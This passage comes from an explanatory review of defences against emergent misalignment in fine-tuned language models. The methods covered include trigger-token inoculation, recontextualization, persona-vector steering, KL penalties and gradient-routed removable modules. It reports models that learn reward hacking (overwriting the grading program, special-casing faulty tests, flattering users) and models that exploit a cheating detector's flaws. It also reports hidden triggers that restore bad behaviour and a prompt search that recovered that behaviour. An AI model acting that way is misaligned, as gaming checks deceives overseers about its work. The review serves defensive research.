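Africa and Holmes had more success with a method that needed much less compute. They froze the model and trained only the numbers that represent the new token, using about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers. They then fine-tuned the model on bad examples with the token alone as the system prompt, added clean examples as Dymkiewicz and colleagues had done, and deleted the token before using the model.

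The test was informative on the harmful-advice and unpopular-taste data. There, typing the English request produced misaligned answers 12 to 32% of the time after stratified inoculation and at most 8% of the time after training with the token. In a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice, the rate was 32% with stratified inoculation and 0.1% with the token. But the token failed on sycophancy and harassment, and one of the three models lost part of the behaviour it was supposed to keep.

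In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, the bad behaviour may have spread beyond its intended context because the training prompts put the token inside ordinary English sentences about an AI assistant in a certain mode. When Africa and Holmes added their token to an English request, the bad behaviour became linked to the English wording, and typing that request produced misaligned answers 28% of the time in one model.

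The bad behaviour is still in the model and returns when the developer puts the token back. Africa and Holmes suggest that a company might use this to give trusted customers access to a dangerous skill. But the protection depends on nobody finding another way to trigger the behaviour. An automated search for prompts recovered most of the behaviour in one of their models and about half in another, though the prompts it found were mostly gibberish or direct requests for bad advice, which a filter could catch.

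### Training on good answers to permissive prompts

In all these versions, the model practises behaving badly in some context. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues proposed a way to avoid that in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025). The model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour. The developer then swaps in a prompt that permits it and trains the model as if it had given the same answer there:

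answer drawn from p(answer | discouraging prompt, question)

training raises p(same answer | permissive prompt, question)

For example, the model might solve a programming problem after reading "Do not cheat on the tests" and then train on that solution with the instruction changed to "You may cheat on the tests". This teaches it to behave well even when it has permission not to. If a few solutions cheat anyway and earn a high score, training links the cheating to the permission, as in inoculation prompting.

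Azarbal and colleagues report that this method kept models from learning to game evaluation criteria instead of answering well, write special code to pass faulty tests, overwrite the program that grades them, and flatter users. One worry is that the model might learn that misbehaviour is acceptable whenever somebody encourages it. Azarbal replied that the largest relative improvement appeared in tests whose prompts encouraged misbehaviour, where inoculation prompting is weakest.

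The method can slow down learning. When training already included a strong monitor for cheating, recontextualised models earned less reward than ordinary ones and did worse at the real task. Azarbal and colleagues answered that the models still improved more than they would have under other restrictions strong enough to prevent the cheating. The method also depends on the model being able to behave well when told to, because it produces its training answers under that instruction. A company that had only bad answers written by somebody else would have to use inoculation prompting or masking instead.

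## Confining what is learned to part of a model or to another model

Linking bad behaviour to a stated context leaves it in the model, where a similar prompt may trigger it. Developers can instead limit how much training changes the model, confine the behaviour to a part of it they later delete, or have a different model learn it.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on bad financial advice. "Give bad advice about money" would fit the data, but so would "give bad advice". The broader lesson is simpler, because the model doesn't have to learn to check the subject first. And since every training question is about money, the loss never penalises bad advice about anything else.

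Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and their colleagues tested whether the broad lesson is easier to learn. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that becoming generally misaligned takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned on one subject, and that the outcome is more stable. According to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, the general solution also reached a lower loss on the narrow data. Training moves the weights in small steps, so it tends to find a nearby solution before a distant one.

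Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and varied how the step size changed during training. They hoped to find a schedule under which the model would learn the advice equally well but behave better on other subjects. None achieved this by a meaningful margin. In most of their combinations of model and dataset, broad misalignment grew as the training loss fell. However, they tried only a few types of schedule, and none of these specified how the model should behave outside finance.

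Some of what researchers count as broad misalignment may be narrower than it looks. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* points out that a model trained on financial advice may give more financial advice when a user asks an open question such as "What is your wish?". A model trained on fiction answered a question about scuba diving with a rambling story, and the usual grading prompt marked such answers as misaligned. This matters most when comparing datasets, because some training subjects appear in answers to ordinary questions more than others do.

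### Features, directions and the "toxic persona"

At each token, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers that later layers use. A direction is another list of the same length that corresponds to a feature of the text, such as sarcasm. Researchers measure how strongly the feature is present by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Real lists have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the model's activity is *h* = (3, 1) and the direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), the strength is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Researchers can then add the direction or remove it:

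steering: *h* + α*v*

removal: *h* − (strength × *v*)

Steering with α = 5 changes the activity to (6, 5) and the strength to 7.6. Removal changes the activity to (1.44, −1.08) and the strength to 0.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this arithmetic in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activity into 2.1 million features, selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after this fine-tuning, and steered the model with each one. They then focused on the ten that affected misalignment most.

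They named the strongest feature the "toxic persona" because in ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features concerned sarcasm, including mock advice about what not to do.

This suggests how training on bad car advice could affect a model's answers on other subjects. A model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and a character who gives dangerous advice about brakes probably gives dangerous advice about medicine too. Fine-tuning can make the bad car advice more likely by making the model more likely to imitate that character, including the character's other habits. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some reasoning models that OpenAI rewarded for bad advice.

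The steering experiments are good evidence that the feature can control misalignment. But different datasets strengthened different features and produced different kinds of bad behaviour, so fine-tuning does more than strengthen a single evil character.

Li, Dai and colleagues doubt that there is a general misalignment direction. They fine-tuned an open model, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, on several bad datasets and calculated a misalignment direction for each. The directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

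Removing the medical model's own direction after training cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.28%. This is possibly because these directions come from average differences in activity, which may also reflect whether the model is writing code or prose. OpenAI's features, which came from pretraining text, worked on both kinds of model.

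Li, Dai and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with original models that they had told to be evil. The correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and bad behaviour averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models in this test, but −0.08 for the models told to be evil. This counts against treating the two as the same thing, but correlations for the models told to be evil ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so there seems to be no standard pattern for an evil persona to compare the fine-tuned models with.

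### Penalising departure from the original model

A developer who doesn't know which direction to worry about can penalise every change in the model's predictions. The training program runs the original model alongside the new one and minimises

L = ordinary loss + λ × KL

KL = Σ p_new(*x*) × log[ p_new(*x*) / p_old(*x*) ]

where the sum runs over every possible next token *x*. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. It is 0 when they are identical, and λ sets how much any difference counts.

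Suppose fine-tuning raises a token's probability to 50%, and treat all other tokens as a single alternative. The KL divergence is 0.51 if the original probability was 10%, but 2.76 if it was 0.1%. The penalty is therefore largest for answers the original model would almost never have given, which include both hitman recommendations and correct answers to a task the model has never seen.

The protection also depends on keeping the penalty in place. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and her colleagues found that even a little further training without the penalty let the misalignment spread.

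### Steering or removing a direction during training

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed a more selective defence in 2025, called preventive steering. The developer first has the model answer the same questions under an "evil" system prompt and a "helpful" one, and subtracts the average activity in one case from the average activity in the other:

*e* = average activity when evil − average activity when helpful

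The difference, *e*, is a persona vector. To keep the model from learning to be evil, the software adds α*e* to the model's activity during fine-tuning, but not when customers use the model. The vector already makes the model more evil during fine-tuning, so training tends to change the weights less in that direction. The written request in inoculation prompting plays the same role.

Concept ablation instead removes the unwanted direction at every training step, so strengthening that direction can't lower the loss and the model has to fit the data some other way. Enkhbayar used a version of this method, fine-tuning with four suspect features switched off. Removing the wrong direction can give bad results, as the rise to 15.28% in Olmo shows, although that removal took place after training. Even when the right direction is removed, the model may learn the same bad behaviour another way.

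Developers can also restrict the weight updates. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) found that the weights change direction much more in training runs where models learn to cheat than in clean runs. Its method allows only updates that lie within a set of directions taken from clean training. The developer needs a clean run but doesn't need to know what the cheating looks like.

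### What these defences cost

Kaczér and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned separately on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. They also tested whether each defence stopped the model from learning what it was supposed to learn. One test used arithmetic with redefined symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. In another, a smaller Qwen model learned school mathematics through reinforcement learning.

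The first three columns of figures are averages over the four bad datasets, calculated from the published results. Broad misalignment was 0.08% before any training.

| Defence | Broad misalignment | Remaining influence | Bad answers on the trained subject | Redefined arithmetic, correct | School mathematics, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 1 | 35.7% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 0.08 | 19.2% | 0% | 87.7% |
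| Preventive steering | 0.8% | 0.04 | 22.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 0.61 | 34.6% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| Random good examples mixed in | 2.2% | 0.11 | 35.5% | 28.5% | 91.3% |
| Selected good examples mixed in | 1.0% | 0.05 | 36.3% | 36.1% | not tested |

The KL penalty removed most of the broad misalignment but stopped the model from learning the redefined arithmetic. It didn't stop the model from learning to answer questions in Faroese, a language it barely knew, so the arithmetic may be an unusually hard case. A penalty on changes in the model's internal activity did almost nothing to prevent misalignment.

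Preventive steering gave the best protection and did not interfere with the redefined arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, however, it left the model far worse at mathematics than before training, when it had answered 66.3% of questions correctly. With weaker steering, the model scored 66.0% after training, so it had not improved. Presumably a model steered towards evil rarely writes good answers for the training to reward.

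Kaczér and colleagues think a defence should preserve bad answers on the trained subject, since a customer may have a legitimate reason to train a model that way. A company that wants a code reviewer would prefer the model to give few bad answers on that subject. Mixing in good examples would disappoint that company, because it leaves the habit of giving such answers fully intact. None of the tests measured whether the models had become better at recognising bad answers.

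The comparison is also limited because most of the scores come from a single training run and because inoculation prompting worked better in a model with 32 billion weights than in this one.

### Storing the lesson in a removable part

All of these defences let the same weights learn from good and bad examples. Gradient routing separates them. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each gradient by a mask that depends on the training example:

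new weight = old weight − (step size × mask × gradient)

In the simplest case, the mask for a marked example is 1 in a chosen part of the model and 0 everywhere else, so only that part learns from the example. The developer deletes that part after training. The researchers call this method "Expand, Route, Ablate". The "expand" step comes first and adds neurons to hold the unwanted material.

Cloud and colleagues found that the removable part also learns related material that the developer has not marked. This is the method's main advantage over deleting the marked text. When they routed one token, "California", to a single position in a model's internal activity, the tokens for Oregon, Texas and Sacramento became associated with that position too. They call this absorption. Once the removable part has learned something useful about a subject, it helps to predict unmarked text on the same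 subject, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version. It treats text differently depending on how sure the developer is about it:

| Training text | Part used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as unwanted | Whole model | Removable part only |
| Uncertain | Whole model | All |
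| Marked as wanted | Everything except the removable part | Everything except the removable part |

The last row teaches the model to manage without the part that the developer will delete.

They tested the method by trying to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered text, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method needed about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

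The removal was also hard to reverse. An attacker who fine-tuned the model on biology needed 350 steps to restore the lost performance, the same number as with the strict filter. The attacker needed only 50 steps against a standard method of making a finished model "unlearn" a subject.

In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unmarked. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unmarked amount. This leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

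The latest version has several removable parts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module always learned from text on its subject, while the rest of the model learned from that text only half the time. The developer can then switch each module on or off:

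layer output = main part + the modules that are switched on

With 800 million weights, one such model performed about as well as five separate models trained on differently filtered text. Switching modules off removed knowledge of a subject nearly as thoroughly as never training on it, and a modest attempt at fine-tuning did not restore that knowledge. The result held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Larger models without the virology module fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology, but they still did better on it than smaller models without the module.

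The method was most useful when the researchers hid half of the labels. A filter misses unlabelled virology articles, so the whole model learns from them, but with this method much of what the model learns from them ends up in the virology module. Roland and colleagues caution that they hid labels at random, while the mistakes of real classifiers are less random. They also don't yet know how to turn such a model into an assistant, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in its products.

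The main drawback of routing for limited-purpose use is that it probably stores the ability to understand insecure code in the same module as the habit of writing it, so deleting the module removes both. A company could keep the module on in its code reviewer and switch it off in its coding assistant, but the assistant would then be less able to notice security holes in its own work.

It is also unclear how well routing works for conduct such as dishonesty or recklessness. The language-model experiments removed subjects and a language, which are easier to label. In a toy experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid towards either diamonds or ghosts. With labels on only 1% of the data, they could still steer it towards diamonds by deleting the ghost module. However, those two behaviours are much easier to separate than helping a user and deceiving one.

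### Giving the bad examples to another model

The strongest separation is to keep the bad examples out of the assistant's training. The developer can still use them to train a separate detector, an option not open to a judge who excludes evidence before trial. For example, a company could train one model on insecure code to recognize it, and train another model without that code to write programs. The first model would check each program before the customer received it.

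The assistant then misses the chance to learn to recognise dangers itself, like the model in Wang, Finlayson and colleagues' experiment that never saw the toxic Reddit posts. An assistant that can't recognise a danger also can't explain it to a user or avoid it halfway through a long task, when the detector may not be checking. Shilov and colleagues point out that filtering also doesn't stop a user from putting the missing information in the prompt.

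Filters also miss some text they should remove and remove some they should keep. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the dangerous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was dangerous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. In the experiment with Spanish, the model's knowledge of the language rose quickly when the filter missed even a small fraction of the Spanish text.

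Misalignment may be easier to detect in a model's internal activity than in its behavior. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones, misalignment appeared on their tests only after the share of bad data reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active at 5%. A developer could therefore treat a rise in the feature's activity as a warning to inspect the data, although it is unclear whether the feature would respond to kinds of misconduct that nobody has studied yet.

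In reinforcement learning, a detector can either screen out answers that look like cheating, so that the model doesn't train on them, or lower their reward. *Steering RL Training* compared the two and found that penalties prevented cheating better, whatever the detector's accuracy. But with a less accurate detector, penalties harmed the model's coding ability more than screening did. The model also sometimes learned to exploit the detector's flaws. If the detector's verdicts affect its rewards, a model can learn about the detector even when bad examples are kept out of its training.

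Kaczér and colleagues found a more indirect use for bad examples. They trained several models to be misaligned and used them only to select good examples for the assistant:

score = (loss of misaligned models − loss of aligned model) / (loss of aligned model + a small constant)

A high score means that the misaligned models gave a good answer a much lower probability than the aligned model did, so training the assistant on such answers should counter misalignment. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, which tended to make the assistant incoherent, so the researchers removed them. Adding the remaining examples, at only 5% of the size of the bad dataset, gave the results in the last row of the table of defences. The examples helped against insecure code even though the models used to select them for that case had trained only on medical, legal and security advice. In practice,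 a developer could also leave out the assistant's bad examples.

### What can pass between models

Separate training doesn't fully isolate the assistant if another model writes some of its training text. In 2025, researchers reported that a model can pick up another model's traits from seemingly unrelated text, which they called subliminal learning. In one example, a model that had been made to favor owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a copy of the same original model also came to favor owls after training on those numbers. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different originals.

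A filter for offensive content would not flag those numbers. A developer who trains a detector on misconduct and then has it write lessons for the assistant may therefore pass on more than the lessons. Using a detector built from a different original model than the assistant should reduce the risk, as should sending the assistant's developers a simple verdict instead of text for training.

Hidden signals from another model (subliminal learning) may also explain some emergent misalignment, since other models wrote most of the bad datasets, but they can't be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the answers with the most downvotes produced broad misalignment, and more of it than training on the answers with the most upvotes. A developer therefore has to worry about bad examples written by people too.
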